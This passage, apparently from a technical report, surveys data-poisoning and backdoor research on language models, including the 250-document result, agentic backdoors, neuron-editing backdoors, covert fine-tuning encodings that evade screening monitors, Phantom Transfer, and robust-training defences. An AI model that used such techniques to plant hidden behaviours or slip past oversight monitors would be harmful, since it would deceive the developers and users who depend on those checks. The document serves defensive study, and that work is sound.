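Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption in what were then the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount usually considered the best use of computing power. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents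 into the data at random and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor was simple. A trigger phrase was supposed to make the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured success by *perplexity*, which is higher for improbable text such as gibberish, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

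The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was just as easy to poison. Souly and colleagues estimate that the Wikipedia attack described by Carlini and colleagues could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that poisoned the largest model, though 0.27% is an upper limit that a real adversary is unlikely to reach.

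To test whether the result depended on the gibberish, the researchers planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from the halfway point. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

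The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even when they contained a similar-looking phrase, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service gave similar results.

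The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the planted behaviours were narrow. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning and feedback stages, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. The figure of 250 documents is best read as a result for one easy behaviour, and a more complicated one might need many more.

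Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both of the last two points a year later. Zhang pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean data to train each as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor survived the clean training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger appeared, and larger models were easier to attack. At 0.0005%, the attack still worked some of the time. However, 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, so Zhang's most reliable attack would be much harder to carry out on a leading model than the gibberish attack.

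Inspecting a document on its own cannot establish whether training on it will do harm, because that depends on what else is in the dataset. The same document was harmless in a dataset with 99 others like it but harmful with 249. Some attacks also leave the bad behaviour out of the data. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model to give a chosen response to a chosen prompt, although neither appears in the training set.

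### The odds of finding one by hand

Suppose, generously, that an expert can recognise any poisoned document on sight. A dataset has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the developer pays experts to read one million documents chosen at random. The probability that they find at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 12 million documents. At one minute each, this is 200,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work for one person. If experts recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, the 22% falls to about 12%.

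Reading a sample of documents is less likely to uncover poisoning in a larger dataset if the number of poisoned documents the adversary needs stays fixed. If the dataset grows to ten billion documents and the adversary still needs only 250, someone who reads a million documents has about a 2.5% chance of finding a poisoned one. If the adversary needed to poison a fixed percentage of the dataset instead, that chance would stay the same as the dataset grew.

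Finding one of the 250 poisoned documents would help a lot if the others resembled it, since the developer could then search for copies. Otherwise, the other 249 would remain in the dataset. Reading samples is still a good way to estimate a dataset's general quality, because ordinary errors are common enough that a sample will contain many of them. Finding rare, deliberate poison requires examining every document, which only software can do, so the developer has to rely on filters that sometimes make errors.

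### Datasets and models from outside

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to read in full, but many developers get them from someone else. Souly and colleagues say that companies often collect fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, although they add that there has been little research on how practical this is. Other developers download a public dataset, or a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned.

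*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (12 November 2026), covers this supply chain for coding agents, which write and run programs. It describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine (remote code execution). A backdoor is more serious in a coding agent than in a chatbot because the agent already has permission to run code.

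An adversary can also plant a backdoor without changing the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) shows that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of the network, can plant one in a capable agent. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Even a complete and accurate record of the training data would not reveal the backdoor. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents can detect these edits by examining the finished model's parameters rather than its history.

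Hashes help only when someone alters a well-known model and passes it off as the original. The altered model's hash then won't match the one the original developer published. If the same person instead uploads the altered model as a new, "improved" version, there is no earlier hash to compare it with, and the uploader can publish a valid hash and signature for it.

Official guidance relies heavily on these tools. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends reliable sources, provenance tracking, hashes and digital signatures. The advice is sensible because it rules out the simplest forms of tampering and makes later investigation easier, but an organisation could follow it carefully and still train on a poisoned page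 from a source it had good reason to trust.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that the integrity of AI systems does not yet have a detailed framework comparable to the one the research organisation RAND wrote for protecting model parameters from theft, which defines levels of security. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance. They also recommend government-run exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models, which would give developers direct evidence of whether their checks detect poisoning.

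## Why filtering does not reliably remove poisoned data

Most filters give every training example a suspicion score and discard those above a threshold. They differ mainly in what the score measures.

### How filters score an example

The simplest kind measures distance. Suppose a spam classifier represents each email x as a list of word counts, which makes the email a point in a space with one dimension per word. Let μ_y be the average of all training emails with the label y. The suspicion score is then

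s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

which is the distance between an email and the average email with the same label. An email that contains most of the dictionary is a long way from either average, so it scores highly. Other filters of this type use the distance to an example's nearest neighbours, or the loss on that example of a model trained on the whole dataset. The developer usually has no clean copy of the data, so all these measurements come from a dataset that already includes the poison.

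Another approach is to test how each example affects the model. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a filter by Nelson and colleagues, compares a model trained on a small set of trusted emails with one trained on the same set plus the email being tested, and leaves out the email if it does harm. This takes an extra training run for every example, which is not feasible for a large neural network. RONI can also miss an attack in which each example does very little harm by itself.

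Neural networks allow a different measurement. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar features. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) showed that backdoors often leave a trace there. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, collects the features h(x) of all the examples with one label, and finds the direction v along which they vary most. The score is

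s(x) = |(h(x) − h̄) · v|

where h̄ is the average of those features, so an example scores highly if it lies far from the average along v. The poisoned examples share a trigger that the network has learned to rely on, and as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, this makes their features line up with one another more than those of clean examples do.

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again. Tran, Li and Madry tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 images for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images in the training data, the network misclassified more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on those images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

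For text, a developer can use a language model as a judge. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the judge was GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model. It read 1,000 examples, listed any suspicious themes, and then removed the examples in the dataset that matched them. A language model can also paraphrase every example, in the hope that the new wording no longer carries the attack.

Filters that discard examples rely on poison either looking unusual or doing visible damage. Cinà and colleagues justify this by reasoning that a poisoned example must differ from the rest of the data to affect training. However, the difference that affects training may not be one that a particular filter measures.

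### Poison designed to pass the filter

Filters that look for outliers work well on accidental errors, which have no reason to resemble good data or each other. An adversary can make poisoned examples resemble both. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters against an adversary who knew about them. Two filters used distances from the class averages, one used the loss, and one used the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The fifth filter removed examples that the main directions of variation explain poorly, which is nearly the opposite of what the spectral signatures method removes.

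The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The adversary could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, so it discarded more examples than the adversary had added.

On the Enron data, a set of 4,137 training emails, about 124 poisoned emails raised the classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. On the IMDB data, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. Both results are for whichever of five filters did best against the attack. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same five filters.

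The filters failed because they compare each example with the rest of the dataset, and the adversary had written part of it. Poisoned examples that resemble one another have close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter gives them low scores. The model also tends to fit a group of similar examples better than a single odd one, which keeps their loss low. Koh and colleagues proved that, for this type of classifier and filter, the adversary loses nothing by using near-identical examples. Filters based on class averages are harder to evade this way, because 3% of the data cannot move an average far. But the adversary can work out how far from the average an example may lie and keep the poisoned examples within that limit.

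The adversary in this attack was very well informed and knew the clean training data, the test data and the learning algorithm. The loss filter did much better when the developer used a different loss function or a less exact training method. The results also depended on the dataset. The attack hardly affected a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish it raised the error rate only from 1% to 8%. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a human reader could have spotted them.

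Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated outlier detector would solve the problem. Even a detector with a perfect model of the clean data can only rule out unlikely examples, and for many ordinary distributions an adversary can skew the averages substantially with plausible ones.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported a similar failure of spectral signatures a year after that filter was introduced. The researchers made clean-label poisoned images whose features were close to those of the class they appeared to belong to. They told the filter which class to examine and let it flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. In most tests, it flagged none of the poisoned images. Choosing 135 images at random would have found at least 15 on average.

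### Backdoors and ordinary features

Each of these attacks defeats particular filters. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that no filter can detect every backdoor without assuming something about the data or the attack.

A feature here is a function φ that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 if it doesn't, which is a broader sense of the word than the network's internal numbers. Examples are "contains cat ears" and "contains a small red square". A classifier learns which features predict which labels. A backdoor trigger is a feature that predicts the label the adversary wants, and nothing in the dataset shows that the adversary put it there.

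Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the cats without changing the labels, which were still correct. Models trained on the result were more likely to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. The researchers then found a backdoor that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make a model trained on the original ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else was in the picture. The data alone gives no basis for a filter to remove the cats in hats but keep the tennis balls.

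Statisticians have good methods for handling outliers when they know the general form of the clean data, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so filters rely on other, often unstated, assumptions. An adversary can use each assumption to work out what to avoid. The spectral signatures method, for example, assumes that poisoned and clean examples have separable internal features, and an adversary can design poison for which this is false. Filters that look for a small trigger miss a larger one, such as a hat. Filters that assume poison reduces accuracy on clean data can miss clean-label attacks, which may not reduce it.

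One could object that a filter ought to flag the tennis balls too, since an adversary can exploit them just as easily. Khaddaj and colleagues build their own filter on a similar thought. They assume that the backdoor trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. Here, a higher output means that the model favours the example's label more strongly. The strength of the feature is

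s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more such example changes the model's behaviour on the others. A photograph of a rare dog breed helps a lot with other photographs of that breed, while one more photograph with grass in it changes very little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that equally many examples share, when part of the poison is already in the training set.

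This assumption is more natural than the others because it follows from what the adversary wants. A backdoor works only if a limited number of examples can take the model from ignoring the trigger to following it, so the trigger's strength must be high at some point as those examples are added. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a filter would have no basis for flagging the planted one instead.

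The researchers estimated strength by training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measuring how each example's presence affected predictions on the others. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another and, in most tests, removed the top-scoring 10%. They tested eight backdoor attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. With the new filter, it was between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two or three percentage points. With spectral signatures, accuracy on triggered images was below 14% for two of the eight.

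The assumption failed once, in a test with 5% poison. Each random half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller subsets fixed this. The researchers also removed 20% of the data in this test instead of 10%, because there was more poison, but a real developer wouldn't know how much there was. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle, because nobody is going to train a large language model 100,000 times to clean its data.

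### Examples that are harmless one at a time

Language-model judges usually read one example at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call this *pointwise* detection and show that it misses attacks whose content is spread across many examples.

The adversary is a customer of a fine-tuning service, who uploads examples to train a customised model. The company screens the uploads, and may also screen later conversations, to stop customers from training the model to help with forbidden tasks. Each example in the attack paired a permitted request with an answer that the original model might well have given. The attacker hid information in the choice of which of several equally natural answers to pair with each request. No single example contained this information, so even a perfect filter that judged examples one at a time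 would have found nothing.

OpenAI's screening accepted the data. The researchers then gave the customised GPT-4o new multiple-choice questions on two forbidden subjects, and it conveyed the right answer 98.4% of the time on one and 100% on the other. They also built two monitors to look for rule violations and anything odd in each conversation. The monitors hardly affected the more successful version of the attack, though together they blocked between 66% and 77% of conversations in older attacks based on ciphers or coded phrases.

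The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, and the adversary already had similar questions with known answers to train on. Davies and colleagues don't consider the attack the most practical way to misuse a model. They also designed it only to evade pointwise checks, which examine each example separately, and a filter that compares examples might do better. However, comparing every pair in a dataset of a million examples would take about 500 billion comparisons, and the pattern may not show up in pairs. Using different wordings for the same answer would also make suspicious groups harder to find, and a smaller model could still learn the code with nine wordings per answer.

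Draganov and colleagues later tested filtering under easier conditions. They rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions, mixed 1,035 encoded examples with 1,035 ordinary ones, and gave a GPT-5 judge a description of the attack and the key to the code. The judge removed every encoded example and kept every ordinary one. So filters can detect this kind of pattern if the developer knows what to look for, but an adversary is unlikely to reveal the key.

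### Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer

In some attacks, nobody knows what the filter should look for. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. In one example, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves most of the model's parameters unchanged.

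Subliminal learning was limited as an attack because it worked poorly when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, and because lists of numbers would look strange in a normal training set. Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer removes both limitations. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favour a particular target and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable sympathy for it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, with entries such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

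The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. After training, the researchers asked each student model 50 versions of a "name your favourite" question and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it, while most models trained on the poisoned data often did. The effect carried over between models from different companies, including from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

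The researchers tried 11 defences on the data, including a baseline that removed 10% of it at random. Some defences used information that no real developer could expect to have. One word-frequency filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and one judge had a full description of the attack, including the target, the method and the model that wrote the data. None of the word-frequency filters or judges caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. They flagged clean data at similar rates, so they probably did little better than chance.

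The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on data that had passed through some of these defences.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Judge told of the attack | Paraphrasing | Spectral signatures | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 72% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 65% | 0% |
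| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the effect of the judge and of paraphrasing marginal. That seems too harsh for paraphrasing, which cut the figure for Reagan by more than two-thirds. But the remaining 24% is still far above the near-zero rate of a clean model, and the figure for the United Kingdom rose. The classifier in the last column was trained on real poisoned examples for these same four targets. It told the five poisoned and clean datasets apart only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but this was enough to stop the attack for Stalin.

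Why the attack works is still unclear. The researchers suggest that all large models may learn similar associations in pretraining, so any of them would link slight habits of wording and framing to the target. Answers to open-ended requests, which leave more room for such habits, carried the bias better than answers to narrow ones. In a related experiment, the researchers biased the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of instructing it. The resulting data was unfiltered and openly praised the target, but it usually influenced students less than the subtle data did. How suspicious a text looks may therefore be a poor guide to what training on it will do.

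### Audits of the trained models

A developer who misses the poison in the data may still notice its effects in the model. Draganov and colleagues tried several kinds of audit on models poisoned with a bias towards Reagan. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model under test and another reviews the conversation, rated the poisoned models about the same as a clean one. Simply asking questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked much better. A GPT-5 judge flagged a problem in 100% of these tests, but also in 30% of tests on the clean model. Starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results.

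The researchers also made a backdoored version, in which models favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. This version too survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. Questioning the model directly or starting its answer for it was much less effective at exposing the backdoor, presumably because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to use it.

### How far the Phantom Transfer results extend

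The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the backdoored one was half poisoned. Success depended on the poisoned share of the data. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This contrasts with the finding that about 250 documents can be enough whatever the size of the dataset. A stranger with a few web pages could not carry out this attack on a large pretraining run, but someone who publishes a whole fine-tuning dataset, or a contractor who supplies one, would be better placed.

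The planted behaviour was also a mild preference, and the researchers didn't test whether the method could plant something more harmful, such as a habit of writing insecure code. All the data were short answers. The researchers thought the examples looked innocent but didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

### What filters do catch

The filters that failed against Phantom Transfer work well on cruder poison. Draganov and colleagues first tried them on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger is an odd made-up word. The basic versions of the word-frequency filter and the judge both removed 100% of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency filter removed no clean examples, while the judge removed 6% of them, some of which were objectionable for other reasons. On a dataset that gives a model Hitler's persona through scattered personal facts, the informed versions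 of both filters caught every poisoned example. On another dataset, built around Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught every poisoned example but the word-frequency filter caught none.

Losing 6% of a fine-tuning set is a minor loss, so running such filters makes sense for most developers. The filters force an adversary to use subtler methods, which take more skill and, in the case of Phantom Transfer, control of much more data. But a high detection rate gives less protection when a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for an attack. If 250 documents can plant a backdoor, an adversary who expects the filter to catch 90% can submit 2,500.

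Draganov and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text of the examples. They point to 2026 work by Minder and colleagues, who compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and by Bergen and colleagues, who analyse which concepts a training set encourages. Like the filter of Khaddaj and colleagues, these methods examine what the data does to a model. An adversary has less freedom to disguise this effect, because the attack must change the model's behaviour to succeed.

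## Learning algorithms that tolerate poisoned data

If a developer's filters miss some of the poisoned data, a learning algorithm may still produce a good model, but any such algorithm can tolerate only a limited amount of bad data. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved in 1993 that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε if an adversary controls a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more of the training examples. For an error rate of 5%, that share is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

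### Where the limit comes from

A simplified version of the proof uses a spam filter. Suppose 5% of all email contains some odd phrase, and the filter has to learn whether those messages are spam. Of 10,000 training messages, the adversary writes 476. The other 9,524 are genuine, and about 476 of them contain the phrase. The adversary puts the phrase in all of its own messages and gives them the wrong label, "legitimate" if genuine messages with the phrase are spam and "spam" if they are legitimate. In both cases, the training data contains about 476 messages with the phrase under each label. No algorithm can do better than guess which label is correct, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 5%.

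In general, the two groups are the same size when the adversary's share p satisfies p = (1 − p)ε, which gives p = ε/(1 + ε). Collecting more data doesn't help, because both groups grow at the same rate.

The proof assumes that the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of inputs and the algorithm's internal state. It requires the algorithm to work for every possible distribution of inputs. Someone building a real spam filter may know enough about email to rule out one of the two cases above, and could then do better than the limit. The proof also requires that the rules the algorithm chooses among include two that conflict as they do in the example, but nearly any useful set of rules does.

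Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate than adversarial ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half, but that against an adversary the error rate essentially cannot fall below the share of bad examples.

Kearns and Li showed that if the adversary's share is under ε/4 (1.25% for a 5% error rate), a learner can reach error rate ε by finding a rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible training examples, though the search may take impractically long. Learning takes more data as the adversary's share approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as ε/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the adversary's share and the limit. An adversary who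 closes nine-tenths of the gap multiplies ε/Δ² by a hundred.

The limit is also far stricter for an algorithm that learns from only one label, such as a filter trained only on spam. For rules of the form "all of these features are present", chosen from 101 yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li proved that the adversary's share must be below ε/100, which is 0.05% for an error rate ε of 5%.

All these results are about average error on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor barely affects. The largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored had only 0.00016% poison in its training data, far below any of these thresholds. An algorithm can therefore meet Kearns and Li's definition of successful learning and still produce a model with a backdoor.

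### Medians and trimmed losses

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data is bad. For example, the mean of nine values of 10 and one of 1,000 is 109, but the median is 10. If an adversary changes the 1,000 to a million, the mean rises to 100,009 and the median stays at 10. To move the median, the adversary has to control about half of the values.

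Ordinary training depends on means. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, computes a *gradient* for each example, which is a list with one number per parameter showing how changing θ would affect the loss on that example. It then averages the gradients and changes θ a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. One example with an enormous gradient can distort the average, just as the value of 1,000 did.

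Replacing the mean with a separate median for each parameter works poorly for large models, because an adversary who cannot move any one median far can still move all of them slightly. If each of a billion parameters is off by 0.01, the parameter vector is off by a Euclidean distance of about 316, since this distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

Another option is to leave out the examples that the model fits worst. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) describes a simple way to do this:

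1. Train a first model on all the data, or start from any other θ.
2. Compute the loss on every example and keep a fixed fraction α of the examples, those with the smallest losses.
3. Update θ using only those examples.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for a set number of rounds.

With α = 0.9 and 1,000 emails, each round trains on the 900 that the current model fits best. An email left out in one round can return in the next if the improved model fits it better. A filter that runs only once, before training, cannot correct its mistakes in this way. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes this method as a training-time defence rather than a pre-training filter.

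The method assumes that clean examples have lower losses than poisoned ones under a roughly correct model, and that the developer has some idea how much of the data is poisoned. The first assumption fails for poison like the near-identical emails of Koh and colleagues, which had low losses. Backdoor triggers are also easy to learn, so backdoored examples may soon be among those the model fits best.

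Trimming adds little computation because training already computes the losses, so it could be used to train a large language model. It might well stop the 250-document attack, because random gibberish is hard to predict and would probably keep a high loss. But it would also remove text in many rare languages and many tables of figures, which are hard to predict too. Trimming would be less likely to stop a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, because the poisoned documents contain fluent text.

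### SEVER

*Sever* (2018) presents an algorithm of the same name that filters examples by their gradients instead of their losses. It first trains a model on all the data and computes the gradient of each example at the resulting θ. Then it finds the direction along which the gradients vary most, discards examples whose gradients lie far out in that direction, and trains again. It stops when the gradients vary no more than those of clean data should. Each round either ends the process or removes at least one example, so the process must end.

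This resembles the spectral signatures filter but uses gradients in place of the network's internal features. Gradients are more directly relevant because an example affects training only through its gradient. Using them also allows a mathematical guarantee, which spectral signatures lack for neural networks in general.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the clean data, namely that its gradients have a limited spread σ in every direction. Suppose poisoned examples make up a share p of the data and their gradients lie a distance L from the clean average, all on the same side. They add roughly p × L² to the variance in that direction. If this is well above σ², the algorithm notices and discards examples. To avoid that, the adversary has to keep L below about σ/√p. But the poison shifts the average gradient by only p × L, which is then at most about

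p × σ/√p = σ√p

The adversary must keep the gradients of poisoned examples small to avoid having the examples removed, which limits their effect. Four times as much poison only doubles the possible shift. *Sever* proves that, with probability at least 9/10, its algorithm returns a θ at which the average clean gradient is close to zero, with an error that grows as σ√p. For a simple model, such a θ is close to the best one, but a neural network can have many such points, some of which give a poor model.

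SEVER would be very hard to use on a large language model because it needs a gradient for every document, recomputed after every retraining. With a billion documents and a billion parameters, that means a billion gradients of a billion numbers each. The guarantee also becomes less useful when poison is very rare. If p is 0.00016%, then σ/√p is about 790σ, so the poisoned gradients could be hundreds of times further out than the clean spread without being detected. They would still have only a tiny effect on the average, but that can be enough to create a backdoor.

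### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of every example without trying to identify the bad ones. Researchers designed it to protect people's privacy by making the result of a calculation nearly the same whether or not any one person's data is included.

The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit and adds random noise at each step. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which poisoned gradients were longer than clean ones and pointed in different directions. Shortening the gradients reduces the difference in length, and the noise partly hides the difference in direction.

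Because of the noise, training on the same data twice gives different models. Let M(D) be the model that a randomised algorithm M produces from the dataset D. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D′) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) ∈ S)

Here ε sets how much privacy the algorithm gives and is unrelated to the error rate in Kearns and Li's limit. S can be any set of models, such as all those that let a certain email through. If D is clean and D′ contains one poisoned example, the poison can multiply the chance that the algorithm produces a model in S by at most e^ε.

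Changing k examples is the same as making k single-example changes in a row, so the factor becomes e^(kε). This property is called group privacy, and *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) points out that it gives a guarantee against poisoning with several examples. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can multiply the chance of a bad model by at most e, or about 2.7, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 with clean data rises to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With 250 examples, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion. Since no probability can be greater than 1, this bound is useless for nearly any outcome a developer would worry about. Bringing the factor back down to 2.7 for 250 examples would require ε = 0.004 and much more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

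In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) state the same bound from the attacker's side. The adversary tries to minimise an objective, such as the average distance between the trained model and the one the adversary wants. Reducing that objective by a factor of τ requires at least (ln τ)/ε poisoned examples. With ε = 0.1, reducing it to a thousandth of its original value takes at least 70.

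The bound can also certify a single prediction, as *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) shows for systems in which many participants train a shared model. Suppose that, averaged over the noise in training, the model gives "spam" a confidence of 0.9 and "legitimate" 0.1. Ignoring a small correction, k poisoned examples can lower the confidence in "spam" to no less than 0.9 × e^(−kε) and raise the confidence in "legitimate" to no more than 0.1 × e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, "spam" is still ahead after ten poisoned examples (0.33 against 0.27), but an eleventh could change the answer.

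The correction arises because DP-SGD satisfies a weaker definition of differential privacy, in which a second parameter, δ, allows the inequality to fail by a small amount. Ma and colleagues proved that without δ, no number of poisoned examples can reduce the adversary's loss to exactly zero, whereas the guarantee with δ does not rule this out.

Differential privacy may protect against poisoning better in practice than the theory suggests. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two kinds of differentially private algorithm. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the theory allows. It isn't clear how much of that gap is due to real protection and how much to weak attacks. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews an early test in which DP-SGD gave some protection against particular kinds of poisoning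 but did poorly against backdoors. It also notes that other researchers concluded that differential privacy cannot defend against poisoning by itself.

DP-SGD changes only how the algorithm handles gradients, so it can in principle train a network of any size. The main problem for a large language model is that the guarantee depends on the *number* of poisoned documents, so a larger dataset does not strengthen the guarantee.

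### A vote among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many models each example can influence, rather than how much it can influence one model. It makes no assumption about what clean data looks like.

The developer chooses a number k and a hash function, which here can be any fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. The developer divides each example's hash by k and uses the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts. The developer then trains one model on each part, and the final system outputs the label that gets the most votes from these models.

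The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to parts in rotation, one inserted example would shift all the later ones into different parts. Training must also give the same result whenever it runs on the same part, so the developer sorts the examples first and fixes the random numbers that training uses.

Inserting or deleting one example then changes one part, so it changes at most one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer therefore cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

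(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

If ties go to the runner-up, n₂ + 1 replaces n₂. This is the certificate.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on an email, with 620 for "spam" and 380 for "legitimate". After 119 inserted or deleted examples, the worst possible result is 501 to 499, and the answer is still "spam". One more could produce a tie at 500, so the certificate is 119 if ties go against "spam" and 120 otherwise. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. The same vote therefore protects against 59 altered examples. With k models, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than k/2 changes.

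The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to calculate any of this. If the data already contains up to 119 inserted examples, the 620–380 vote still proves that the system would have given the same answer without them. Wang and Feizi (2023) explain in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a cleanly trained system. The certificate doesn't show whether the answer is right, because all thousand models can make the same mistake.

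### Certificates on image data

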